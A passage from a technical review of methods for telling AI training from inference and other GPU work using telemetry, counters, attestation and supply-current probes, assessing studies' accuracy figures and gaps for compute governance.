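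A second experiment used versions of the same benchmarks that split the work among separate processes, and varied how many ran in parallel. The F1 fell to 85%. Accuracy improved when each level of parallelism had its own label, which suggests that changing a program's settings can alter its power signature enough to affect classification. In a preliminary test, the classifier could also tell the two kinds of implementation apart with an F1 of 88%, so it partly recognizes how a program is written rather than what it calculates.

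Both teams had trouble with IS and with EP, a benchmark whose parallel parts hardly communicate. Copos and Peisert explain that EP draws nearly constant current, so there is little pattern to learn. AI inference could be hard to classify for the same reason if decode looks steady at the sensor's sampling rate.

| Study | Data | Classes | Method | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | One minute of seven GPU sensors, V100 cluster | 26 neural networks, all in training | Random forest on 28 summary numbers | 93.0% accuracy |
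| Weiss and colleagues | The same sensors over the whole job | The same set of networks | Means or deviations in 100 or 1,000 windows, three standard classifiers | Over 95% accuracy |
| Copos and Peisert | Current into one rack without GPUs | 10 scientific benchmarks | Random forest on two-second windows | Average F1 of 0.73 with one program running |
| Köhler and colleagues | Power of one server, using its ordinary processors | 6 scientific benchmarks | Nearest neighbour on four-second windows | Average F1 of 0.98, or 0.85 with varied parallelism |

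None of the four studies used jobs from ordinary users. Gallo, White and colleagues at the University at Buffalo came closer. They combined accounting and performance data from supercomputer jobs with records of which application each job had launched, and found that widely shared scientific programs have characteristic signatures. The performance data came from inside the servers, so the result doesn't show that power data alone would be enough to classify real jobs.

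Power records can also be useful without a list of known programs. One pipeline for the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee groups jobs by the shape of their power curves, then judges whether a new job resembles an existing group or is new. Its developers tried it on more than 60,000 jobs from 2021. Flagging a job as new avoids forcing it into an old class, but someone still has to find out what the program is.

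Computing centres also have simpler reasons to look at accelerator records, such as judging how efficiently researchers use the machines and planning future ones. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues describe how Indiana University tracks GPU use for these purposes on two systems, one of them devoted mainly to deep learning. The university reads utilization through NVML and matches it to the job logs. The team adds that centres should also pay attention to the types of research involved.

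### From known programs to unknown ones

Being able to separate ResNet from VGG with a minute of readings doesn't mean that separating training from inference is easy, even though the second task has only two classes instead of 26. Each of the 26 classes is narrow enough that a classifier can succeed by memorizing how much memory a network occupies. Training covers thousands of different networks and settings, so the classifier has to find a pattern that they share and that inference lacks. It can't learn that pattern from a dataset that contains only training jobs.

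Copos and Peisert accept that their method recognizes only programs it has learned. They consider this tolerable because 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the work at many scientific computing centres, and those applications change slowly. That is reasonable for a laboratory with stable users and codes, but much less so for frontier AI, because a developer's next large model is new almost by definition and its training software changes constantly.

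The labelled MIT jobs are also very small by the standards of current regulation. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, its training state takes up 5.4 GB and fits easily on one V100, while the 70-billion-parameter example needs 1,120 GB. None of the networks needed its layers or parameters split across chips, so the data can't show how the resulting communication affects power and utilization.

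Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything either, and Copos and Peisert explicitly exclude evasion from their study. Although the MIT jobs ran on a working cluster, the researchers chose the networks, wrote the scripts and labelled the output. Ordinary users of the same cluster ran many exploratory jobs with irregular and unpredictable phases, which would probably be harder to classify.

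The studies show that easily collected readings contain a lot of information about what a chip is computing. Weiss and colleagues needed no access to code or data, and even readings from a sensor on a whole rack's power supply were enough to distinguish several programs. This helps an inspector but puts the owner's privacy at risk. If seven readings can identify a network from a known list, they may also reveal trade secrets. Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that analysing certain kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

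### The 95% figure in a policy argument

Heim and colleagues cite these experiments when discussing how a cloud provider might sort customers' work into design, training, enhancement and deployment. They write that classifiers using the MIT data have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. This is a fair description of Weiss and colleagues' work, but in this context a reader could easily mistake the figure for the accuracy of telling training from deployment, which neither MIT study measured.

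Heim and colleagues then say that research on other kinds of high-performance computing has reached similar accuracy, including with classifiers that use only power data. That holds for Köhler and colleagues' first experiment, but not for Copos and Peisert's results as a whole. Heim and colleagues also cite a paper by Banjongkan and colleagues here, but going by Tang and colleagues' description, it appears to predict the status of jobs from a centre's logs rather than identify what the jobs compute.

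The policy paper warns about these results, for example about a 5% error rate, but does not mention a more basic problem. Every labelled MIT job was training, so the studies did not measure the right thing.

This weakens one piece of support for Heim and colleagues' judgement that detecting large-scale pre-training and inference is "likely feasible", but doesn't refute it. Their other reasons are that a provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and can look for steady use of the arithmetic units, particular patterns of communication among servers, and little internet traffic. Those are plausible signs of a frontier training run, but the job-record studies didn't test them. Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 experiment, which labelled training, inference and other work separately, is much better evidence on the question.

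The MIT data also have a reputation for including large language models. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center*, used the data to predict GPU power 90 seconds ahead, and write that the workload includes training such models. The labelled language models they list are BERT, with 189 jobs, and DistilBERT, with 172. They also report that the cluster's 448 GPUs together peaked at 45 kilowatts, or about 100 watts each. A V100 can draw 250 watts or more, so even the cluster's peak was far below the sustained heavy load of a frontier training run.

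### Records from newer clusters

More recent studies use better instruments and cover newer chips, but they still mostly address the operators' questions. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. It sorts the jobs by which of the GPU's arithmetic units they keep busy, and finds that jobs using the tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication, typically have higher utilization. It also measures how unevenly a job spreads work over its GPUs and how steady its activity is over time.

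Tensor-core activity could help separate AI jobs from scientific codes that don't use tensor cores. It is less promising for separating training from inference, since both consist largely of matrix multiplication. The measures of balance and steadiness may be more useful for that, because ordinary data-parallel training should keep its chips about equally busy, while a chatbot's load varies with the requests it receives. But an operator can also balance inference well, so these measures would need testing on labelled jobs.

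*Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) uses a year of records from Polaris, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 2,240 NVIDIA A100 chips. It reports that allocating GPU memory does not in itself change how much power a chip uses, so memory allocation and power readings give a classifier separate information. A power meter alone also can't reveal the large memory footprint of an optimizer's state unless the chip is reading or writing that state.

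*Minos* (April 2026) comes closer to the three classes a regulator would want. Its benchmarks include training of the language model LLaMA2-7B, inference with the same model and with LLaMA3.1-8B, training of an image classifier, and scientific simulations, two of which have machine learning built in. Recording LLaMA2-7B in both training and inference is useful because differences between the two recordings can't come from the model's size or architecture. But *Minos* is meant to group programs by power use and performance, and those groups need not separate training from inference. Someone managing power might reasonably group a long prefill with a training step, while an inspector would need to tell them apart.

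## Experiments with the chip's own counters

The records from computing centres did not show whether a classifier can separate training from inference across many different models. To test this, Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) built a dataset of labelled runs of training, inference and unrelated programs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. They presented the results at a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

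### The runs

The two researchers recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, core clock speed, memory clock speed, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server.

| Class | Runs | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 | 180 ordinary runs of models such as ResNet, BERT and GPT-2; 72 that split batches across GPUs; 152 fully sharded runs with 7 to 70 billion parameters; 42 of low-rank fine-tuning |
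| Training, disguised | 421 | Training that the researchers altered to look like something else |
| Inference | 352 | 264 of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of others such as speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 with the GPU idle, 14 miscellaneous |

The GPUs ranged from a laptop RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory to a B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. The largest model in the inference runs was a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The paper gives the number of distinct workloads as 149, 152 or 162 in different places, which works out to roughly nine runs per workload. The experiments took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes per run.

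### From readings to a label

A program cuts the readings into windows and calculates 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most of these are simple statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings (117 in total). Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely utilization, power and memory use match their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. If a job's power rises and falls every five seconds, its autocorrelation at five seconds is high. The remaining 34 include the ratio of power to utilization, the rate at which memory fills up, and the share of time the GPU is idle.

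The features go to a random forest of 400 decision trees. The version meant for practical use has two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to decide whether the work is machine learning, because memory use and sustained power draw separate AI well from most other work. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels.

Rahman and Tajdari removed the levels to stop the forest from simply recognizing the models and GPUs in its training data, and because an evader could adjust the levels to match those of a chip that normally does inference.

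Classifying in two steps also avoids an error that a single three-class classifier can make. Suppose a single classifier gives a window a 34% chance of being training, 31% inference and 35% other work. It would label the window "other", even though the window has a 65% chance of being machine learning. With two steps, the first labels the window as machine learning, and the second distinguishes only between training and inference.

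### Results

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs at random into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. All windows from the same run stayed in the same group. With 30-second windows, the forest correctly labelled 98.21% of windows as training or not training. Recall for training was 98.90%, and the false-positive rate was 3.06%. In a data centre where only one window in a hundred was training, about three out of four alarms would be false at those rates. The forest gives a probability of training, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator might accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a cloud provider would want fewer.

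The better algorithms had similar accuracy. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, reached 98.14%, and a support vector machine reached 96.19%. Logistic regression, which only adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.81%. Rahman and Tajdari conclude from this gap that the forest benefits from combinations of features. But logistic regression classified about nine in ten windows correctly, so most of them were not very hard to classify.

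Accuracy varied little with the length of the telemetry window. It was 98.15% with five seconds, 98.81% with ten, and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds, so an inspector could get an answer from five seconds of data.

This is surprising if the classifier depends on the rhythm of training. A five-second window contains five readings, is too short for calculating a ten-second autocorrelation, and barely fits one four-second step of a 1,024-chip run. The forest must be getting most of its accuracy from something else, probably levels or very brief fluctuations. It had access to levels because the comparison of algorithms used all 166 features. Rahman and Tajdari give no separate accuracy for the second forest, which doesn't use absolute levels. That figure would be better evidence of whether the method can handle an unfamiliar model.

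Several other tests held out more than individual runs:

| What the researchers held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Runs, with all GPU models pooled | 98.21% |
| One undisguised workload at a time | 97.6% on average |
| Runs, with a separate classifier for each GPU model | 95.14% on the laptop to 100% on the A100s |
| One GPU model at a time, with training data from the other eight | 100% on eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |
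| All GPU models but one | Above 90% between data-centre GPUs; often below 50% from consumer to data-centre GPUs |

The 97.6% is the most useful of these numbers for an inspector because it comes from unfamiliar workloads. Encouragingly, it is only slightly lower than the headline figure, but it is an average, and the paper doesn't include the result for the worst workload. A held-out workload may also closely resemble one in the training data. For example, the inference runs include several sizes of Qwen-2.5, and holding out one size would leave the others.

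The classifier handles a new GPU model much better when trained on eight others than when trained on one. This may be because decision trees split data at thresholds taken from the training data, such as 80 watts of power. If all of that data comes from a laptop, almost every window from a data-centre GPU may fall on the same side of a threshold, which makes the split useless. Training on eight GPU models forces the forest to use splits that work over a wide range of power and memory.

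Most of the held-out GPUs were closely related to one in the training data, though. The two A100s differ mainly in memory, and the H100s and H200 belong to the same generation. The B200 was the only data-centre GPU with no other data-centre GPU from its generation to train on, so its result is the best evidence about future chips. The paper reports that result as 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the table, both of which are very good. All nine GPUs came from NVIDIA, however. Rahman and Tajdari leave AMD and Huawei chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's accelerators to future work.

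### What the 98% covers

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.21% as a baseline for when no one is trying to evade the classifier. But the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, leaving out only eight that were too short, so it must include nearly all of the disguised runs. These make up about half of all the training runs. Because each workload had about nine runs, a disguised run in the test group almost always had other runs of the same workload in the classifier's training data. The 98.90% recall is therefore an average over undisguised training runs and disguises the classifier had already learned. Its results against disguises it had not learned are lower and vary widely.

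The false-positive rate seems to conflict with another result. All the disguised runs are training, so every false positive comes from inference or other honest work. Yet Rahman and Tajdari also report that the pooled classifier was 100% accurate on new runs of undisguised work. Both results can be true if the 100% figure scores whole runs, so that a few misclassified windows don't count, or if it comes from a classifier trained only on undisguised runs. In the second case, learning to catch disguised training would have made the classifier more likely to flag honest customers. A cloud provider would need to know whether this happened, but can't tell from the paper.

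How the false positives are distributed also matters. If they fall at random, a provider can wait for several flagged windows in a row before acting, and most false alarms will disappear. But if they come mainly from a few kinds of inference, the classifier will repeatedly flag a customer who runs one of those kinds all day, and waiting for more windows won't help.

Serving many users at once is probably the most important kind of inference missing from the data. Rahman and Tajdari list it among the gaps, along with data processing and predictive analytics. A GPU in such a service mixes prefill for new prompts with decode for conversations already under way. It can stay busy for hours, which makes it harder to tell apart from training than a GPU that answers a single user. The 3.06% may therefore be too low for the data centres where the classifier would mostly be used. It could also be too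 high, if a constantly changing stream of requests looks unlike the regular steps of training. Recordings from a real service are needed to find out.

Scale is another gap, because no experiment used more than one server of eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari reasonably expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but they have not tested this. Large runs also divide the work in more ways than a single server can, and each way changes what an individual GPU does.

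The runs also lasted less than three minutes. A GPU may still be warming up in that time, and loading the model and data takes up a large part of the recording. Some of the 166 features describe how memory use changes during the first 30 seconds of a run and how long it takes to level off. These can help a cloud provider who monitors every job from the beginning, but an inspector who arrives in the middle of a three-month run will have no record of its start. Long runs also include events that rarely occur in a three-minute run, such as testing the model, saving its parameters, and restarting after a hardware failure.

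Rahman and Tajdari report that they detected training on several GPUs especially well, and they attribute this to traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server. But they also list NVLink traffic among the signals that a future monitor could add, so their own classifier could have detected it only indirectly, if at all. The classifier may instead have used something unrelated to communication. The paper mentions a ranking of the most important features, which would help to decide this, but the chart it refers to shows detection rates.

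Most of these gaps would be easy to fill. The code for the workloads is public, so other researchers could rerun the experiments with whole families of models held out, report the second forest's accuracy separately, and add a realistic serving workload. The gap in scale would be harder to fill, because few people outside the large AI companies can run thousands of GPUs and publish the readings.

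### How much a power reading captures

The classifier also depends on what NVML's readings measure. For example, a GPU's power draw can change many times within a second, but the experiments recorded one value per second.

Suppose that each value is a snapshot, taken once a second, and that a training step takes 1.05 seconds. Each snapshot falls slightly earlier in the step than the one before, so the recording would show power rising and falling every 21 seconds, although nothing in the job repeats at that rate. A job with a step of exactly one second would appear to draw constant power. If each value is instead an average over the past second, it covers 95% of the 1.05-second step, and the rise and fall almost disappears.

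The same job can therefore show a strong rhythm, a false one or none, depending on how the sensor works. Rahman and Tajdari don't say which kind of reading their GPUs provide or whether all nine models behave alike, though they list faster sampling as future work. A classifier that has learned a false rhythm may do well on the GPUs in its training data but could fail if a new chip or a software update changes how the sensor averages its readings.

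The researchers checked NVML's power readings against an independent meter, a smart plug that measured the power of a whole desktop computer with an RTX 5080 once a second. They ran 49 workloads and matched 13,571 pairs of readings. For the 13 undisguised workloads, each extra watt reported by NVML corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall. They take this as confirmation that NVML accurately tracks changes in the GPU's power.

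The comparison with the smart plug is good evidence that NVML's readings are roughly right, though the fit was loose. Predictions of wall power from the NVML reading were typically off by 38 watts, more than the 22 watts the GPU drew when idle. A computer's power supply wastes some electricity as heat, so accurate readings should give a slope a little above one. The measured slope was lower, which may be because NVML reads slightly high on this GPU or because small mismatches in timing flattened the slope. The smart plug was no faster than NVML, so the comparison can't show how either handles changes within a second. A result from one desktop card also doesn't necessarily apply to a data-centre GPU in a server with seven others.

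The wall meter detected heavy CPU use that NVML missed because NVML measures only the GPU. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs, when the CPU was under heavy load. A second meter outside the GPU can therefore help even if the GPU's own readings are accurate.

Utilization is also a coarser measurement than its name suggests. It is roughly the share of time the GPU's engine is active, and an engine can be active while most of its cores are idle. A GPU can therefore show 100% utilization in NVML while doing very little arithmetic.

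### What more detailed counters add

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides more detail than NVML but less than a full profiler. It separately reports the share of clock cycles in which the cores have work, the tensor cores are running, the memory is moving data, and the GPU is doing 64-bit arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their result is a minimum, because a monitor with more information can only do better. That should be true for the workloads they tested, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on others.

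Harvard's Kempner Institute uses DCGM counters in a dashboard that sorts GPUs into twelve categories. Its *Workload Classification & Health States* gives the rules, which the dashboard applies in order until one fits. The dashboard labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" if its tensor cores are running at least 50% of the time and its cores have work at least 60% of the time. It labels a GPU as scientific computing if the GPU does 64-bit arithmetic at least 20% of the time and its cores have work at least 50% of the time.

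Simulations are easier to recognize with the 64-bit counter than with NVML. But the institute describes the "tensor-heavy" category as training or large-scale inference, so the dashboard doesn't try to separate the two. It doesn't need to, because it is meant for finding badly used GPUs. Still, this suggests that an average of these counters isn't enough for a regulator, for the same reason that a threshold on arithmetic intensity isn't.

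A classifier can also put decode in a misleading category. The core activity counter includes cycles in which a core has work assigned but is waiting for memory, so a GPU that decodes for a few users might count as "compute-heavy" even though memory limits it. Using the memory counter as well would give a better indication.

The hardware can provide far more. According to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), an H100 has 2,785 raw counters, from which NVIDIA's software can derive about 236,000 measurements. Software can also read counters at fixed intervals while a program runs, which shows changes within a single small program on the GPU. With short enough intervals, this could reveal a 47-millisecond optimizer update as a burst of memory traffic with almost no arithmetic. The paper is about predicting the speed of programs, so it doesn't test this use.

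### Wave and the size of a model

Detailed counters can also reveal a model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks inference this way, using NVIDIA's kernel profiler. A model's hidden size determines the size of the matrices it multiplies, and larger matrices take more operations and load more data. Counters for the matrix multiplications therefore put upper and lower bounds on the model's size.

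The instructions in the project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describe two checks, one for a minimum model size and one for a maximum. The first would interest a customer who suspects that a cloud provider is running a smaller model than the one they paid for. The program looks for a model below the claimed minimum that would fit the measurements, and finding one indicates a violation. The researchers tested the minimum-size check with versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer GPUs and an H100, using claimed sizes of 75% and 125% of the true size.

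Rahman and Tajdari instead write that *Wave* identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters. The repository's instructions don't include a test of that kind. *Wave* may use similar methods to reach both results, but the 87–93% figure should not be compared with the 98.21%, because it doesn't measure how well a classifier separates training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari attribute an overhead of 1,200–5,300% to *Wave*. This figure also calls for caution because it rests on their account. The repository has a test that times inference without the profiler, with a single timing counter, and with the full set of counters, but its instructions don't state the results. Such a high overhead is plausible for a tool that stops to measure each small program separately. *Wave* needs only a couple of generated tokens for its minimum-size test, which limits the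 delay.

That account warrants some caution. Rahman and Tajdari's reference list gives *Wave* a title about "workload-aware verification", which is not its published title, and gives *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* a title about detecting machine-learning training, which that paper doesn't try to do. Titles sometimes change between drafts, and errors in a reference list don't affect the paper's own measurements, but its descriptions of other people's results are worth checking against the originals.

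*Wave* also shows that counters detailed enough to put bounds on a model's size may reveal part of its design, which developers often keep secret. Rahman and Tajdari, by contrast, can fairly claim that nine coarse readings reveal no parameters, training data or code. An inspector who wants finer measurements may need to keep them inside a sealed system that releases only the final label.

### When the operator is the suspect

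A reading passes through several programs between the sensor and an inspector. The GPU's firmware, the software built into the device, collects it, and the driver passes it to NVML. A monitoring program then requests it from NVML, and the result travels over a network. An operator under suspicion could interfere at almost any point.

Rahman and Tajdari set out three protections that would have to exist before anyone could rely on their classifier in that situation.

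The first is a protected path for reading the counters. An operator with full control of the server could otherwise replace the true values with invented ones before the monitoring program receives them. The program would have to get its readings from a part of the GPU that the operator can't alter, such as firmware that the chip verifies at every startup.

The readings also need a digital signature, made with a secret key inside the hardware, so that nobody can change them on the way to the inspector. An operator could still save signed readings from an innocent job and send them again later. To prevent this, the inspector can send a new random number with each request and require the GPU to include it in the signed reply, since old recordings would contain the wrong number.

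Finally, the inspector has to know that the monitoring program is the right one. An operator could leave the readings alone and replace the classifier with a version that labels everything as inference. To rule this out, the hardware would check the program when it starts and provide signed evidence of which code and classifier are running.

All three protections are needed, because an operator needs only one weak point. Signatures prove where a reading came from and that nobody changed it, but not that the sensor was accurate.

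According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their work leaves these hardware problems open.

The closest existing technology is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read. Cloud companies use these environments to process customers' secrets, and one could in principle hold the monitoring program and its signing key. But researchers have broken several of them, including Intel's, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's version for the H100. NVIDIA explicitly says its version isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. That may be acceptable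 to a company renting a server, because the server's owner has little reason to attack it in a laboratory, but a government that owns the chips and wants to hide a training run has both the reason and the means. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also doubts whether the security assumptions are acceptable for monitoring AI, although she sees the appeal of replacing trust in people with limits that others can verify.

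Protecting customers' data can also conflict with monitoring. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that counters and traces are disabled inside a trusted execution environment, along with other debugging features. There is good reason to disable detailed counters, because they could leak information about the protected work, but a classifier that needs them cannot work without them. Coarse readings such as total power leak less, and chip makers may be able to keep them available.

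*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores what an inspector could do without trusting any of the GPU's readings. The inspector sends the GPU a puzzle based on a fresh random number and measures how long a correct answer takes. One kind of puzzle occupies many cores at once, another requires a long sequence of calculations that can't run in parallel, and a third consists of large matrix multiplications for the tensor cores. A fourth test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by timing how quickly the GPU reads and processes it. If the GPU is busy with another job, that job and the puzzle compete for the same circuits, and the answer comes late. An inspector could use this to check whether chips that an operator has declared idle have capacity to spare, though the tests use some extra power and produce some heat. A late answer doesn't identify the other job,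 which could be training, inference or a weather simulation.

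## Recognising training from a chip's supply current

An inspector who doesn't trust a GPU's own readings can measure the current supplied to it. Simone Gargiulo of Pivotal Research and Gabriel Kulp of Intelligence Security Laboratories tried this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026. They could usually tell, using a classifier on five seconds of one GPU's supply current, whether the GPU was training a language model, running one, or doing something else.

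### What the probe detects

The two researchers used a Rogowski coil, a thin spiral of wire that bends into a loop around a cable, so nobody has to cut the cable or touch the chip. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which induces a voltage in the coil. This voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so the probe's electronics add it up over time to recover the shape of the current. The loop went around all the positive wires of the GPU's auxiliary power supply but not the return wires, because the opposing currents would have cancelled out.

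A steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage in the probe. The probe therefore gives the same reading whether a GPU draws a constant 100 watts or a constant 600. It works from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz. If the GPU's average current jumps to a new level and stays there, the reading jumps too, but mostly fades within about ten milliseconds. According to a distributor's page, Meilhaus' *Micsig RCP Series Rogowski AC Current Probes*, some probes in the same series work down to 2 hertz, but those are built for much larger currents.

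A training step that lasts half a second repeats at 2 hertz, far below the lowest frequency the probe can measure. The step is still detectable because the current also fluctuates hundreds or thousands of times a second, and these fast fluctuations get stronger and weaker during the step. Gargiulo and Kulp track this with the envelope, which is the root-mean-square strength of the signal over each two-millisecond window. A "quiet" phase in their recordings therefore has weak fluctuations, but not necessarily low power.

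The probe also misses any current that the GPU draws through its motherboard slot. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, lists this among the limits of a later experiment with the same models of GPU and probe.

### The recordings

All the recordings came from a single H200 NVL, the version of the H200 that plugs in as a card and gets most of its power through a cable.

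| Class | Recordings | What the GPU was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 510 | Full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning, and training with gradient accumulation, for each of 17 language models |
| Inference | 170 | Running the same 17 models on 512-token texts, without generating any new tokens |
| Non-AI | 250 | 24 single operations such as sorting, Fourier transforms and copying memory, plus an idle GPU |

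In gradient accumulation, the GPU adds up the gradients from several small batches before each optimizer update. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and two were mixture-of-experts models. The researchers recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time so that earlier activity on the GPU wouldn't affect the result. Each five-second recording holds about 49 million readings, or nearly 10 million a second. The 930 recordings add up to 78 minutes. Another 680 recordings contain training that the researchers disguised.

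The inference recordings make the test demanding. Each model processed texts of the same length and in the same batch size as in training, so the classifier couldn't use a shortcut such as associating bigger batches with training. Processing text in parallel like this is prefill, which has about the same arithmetic intensity as training.

The non-AI class is a less demanding test. A real simulation mixes many operations and often exchanges data with other chips, but each recording in this class repeats a single operation for five seconds. Some of these, including 16-bit matrix multiplication, are also the main operations in language models. The classifier's success with isolated operations doesn't show how it would label a weather simulation.

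### Accuracy on unfamiliar models

The classifier uses 30 features. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, meaning how the signal's strength divides among slow and fast fluctuations. The other eight describe the envelope, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. Doubling every reading in a recording would leave all 30 unchanged, so the classifier can't distinguish training from inference by how much current the chip draws.

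Two random forests use these features in sequence, as in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp divided the data into five groups and kept all of a model's recordings in the same group, so the classifier was tested only on models it hadn't been trained on. They repeated this with different divisions and random seeds. On average, the classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.955. Always answering "training" would have been correct 54.8% of the time.

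The more exact accuracy figure, 96.6%, means about 32 of the 930 labels were wrong. The two scores don't show which ones, which an inspector would want to know. If the classifier mistook 16 training recordings for inference and 16 inference recordings for training, accuracy would be 96.6% and macro-averaged F1 would be 0.958, very close to the published results. The false-positive rate on inference would then be 9%, which is high for a monitor that gives a new label every five seconds.

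The effective sample is also smaller than 930, because ten recordings of the same model doing the same thing are nearly copies of one another. There are only 17 distinct examples of inference, and some of those are related. Qwen3 appears in three sizes, so holding out one size can leave the others in the training data.

Kimpson has since repeated the analysis on the published recordings, with 25 features and about a fiftieth of the original sampling rate. He got 90.8% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.891. With randomly shuffled labels the F1 fell to 0.306, so the signal is real. Gargiulo and Kulp report about 95–96% accuracy at similar sampling rates, which suggests that the last few points depend on how one processes the data.

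When the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%, or about 50 wrong labels instead of 32. Accuracy was even lower, at 92.1%, at twice that rate, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### Which frequencies carry the information

Slow sampling works because almost all of the signal's power is at low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp compared the spectra of the forward pass, the backward pass, the optimizer update and inference, using the recordings of full and low-rank fine-tuning. Frequencies above 20,000 hertz accounted for 0.41% of the signal's power in the forward pass, 0.45% in the backward pass, 1.47% in the update and 0.39% in inference. The forward pass and inference should be nearly the same, because inference here is just a forward pass. The update's higher share may only mean that background noise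 makes up more of the total when the rest of the signal is weak.

The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz, and a rough calculation suggests one reason. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers and processed eight 512-token texts at a time, which takes about 66 trillion operations for a forward pass. If an H200 runs at 40% of its peak speed, each layer takes about five milliseconds, so any pattern that repeats with every layer has a frequency close to 200 hertz. The backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic per layer, so its pattern would repeat at about 100 hertz. If this is right, the classifier is partly detecting that the GPU goes through the layers at two different speeds, which is a fairly basic property of training. The frequencies would change with the model and batch size.

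### The quiet update

The researchers write that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. They had predicted that the update would draw little current because it is limited by memory, and the recordings show a short, deep dip in the current's envelope at each update.

To measure it, they average the envelope over 20 milliseconds, find the lowest point in the recording, and compare it with the typical level:

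depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) / (median of the envelope)

The forward and backward passes are fairly flat, so their depth is near zero. In recordings of disguised low-rank fine-tuning, the median depth was about 0.68, meaning the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. An idle GPU is also quiet, but its remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. During an update, more than half of the remaining power is below 10 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp use the depth and this low-frequency share in an extra rule that can change a label from inference to training. Because they set the rule's threshold to avoid relabelling any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, the lack of extra false alarms on those recordings doesn't show how the rule would perform on new ones.

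Memory speed may not fully explain the dip. In the same disguised recordings, the update took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five-second window. Moving the data for a low-rank update could take well under a millisecond. If the 50 milliseconds are a single update, the GPU probably spent most of that time on software overhead, as in the slow updates that *Chronicals* measured. The current would dip in either case, but developers remove overhead when they want faster training, whereas they can't make a full update faster than the memory allows.

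### Which optimizer fits in 141 GB?

The length of a full update depends on the optimizer, but the description of the experiments gives only the batch sizes and text lengths, not the optimizer or the numerical precision. Most of the models can't have been trained with the standard recipe of 16 bytes per parameter, at least if everything was kept in the GPU's memory. An H200 has 141 GB, according to a table from the cloud vendor Spheron. With that recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB and just fits, but a 9-billion-parameter model needs 144 GB. Eleven of the seventeen models have at least 9 billion parameters.

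The largest, with 21 billion parameters, leaves room for only 6.7 bytes per parameter, and some of that has to go to activations. Here is how several recipes would work out at the H200's full memory speed:

| Optimizer | Memory for 21 billion parameters | Fits in 141 GB | Shortest possible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard mixed precision | 336 GB | No | 122 ms |
| Adam, everything in 16 bits | 168 GB | No | 61 ms |
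| Adam, with its two averages in 8 bits | 126 GB | Yes | 44 ms |
| Plain gradient descent in 16 bits, with no averages | 84 GB | Yes | 26 ms |

The optimizer state could also have been in the server's main memory, but that would be slow. Sending 42 GB of 16-bit gradients there would alone take around 0.7 seconds over a fast PCIe connection, and the whole accumulation cycle for this model took 1.06 seconds, including the arithmetic for three small batches. An optimizer that uses little memory seems more likely.

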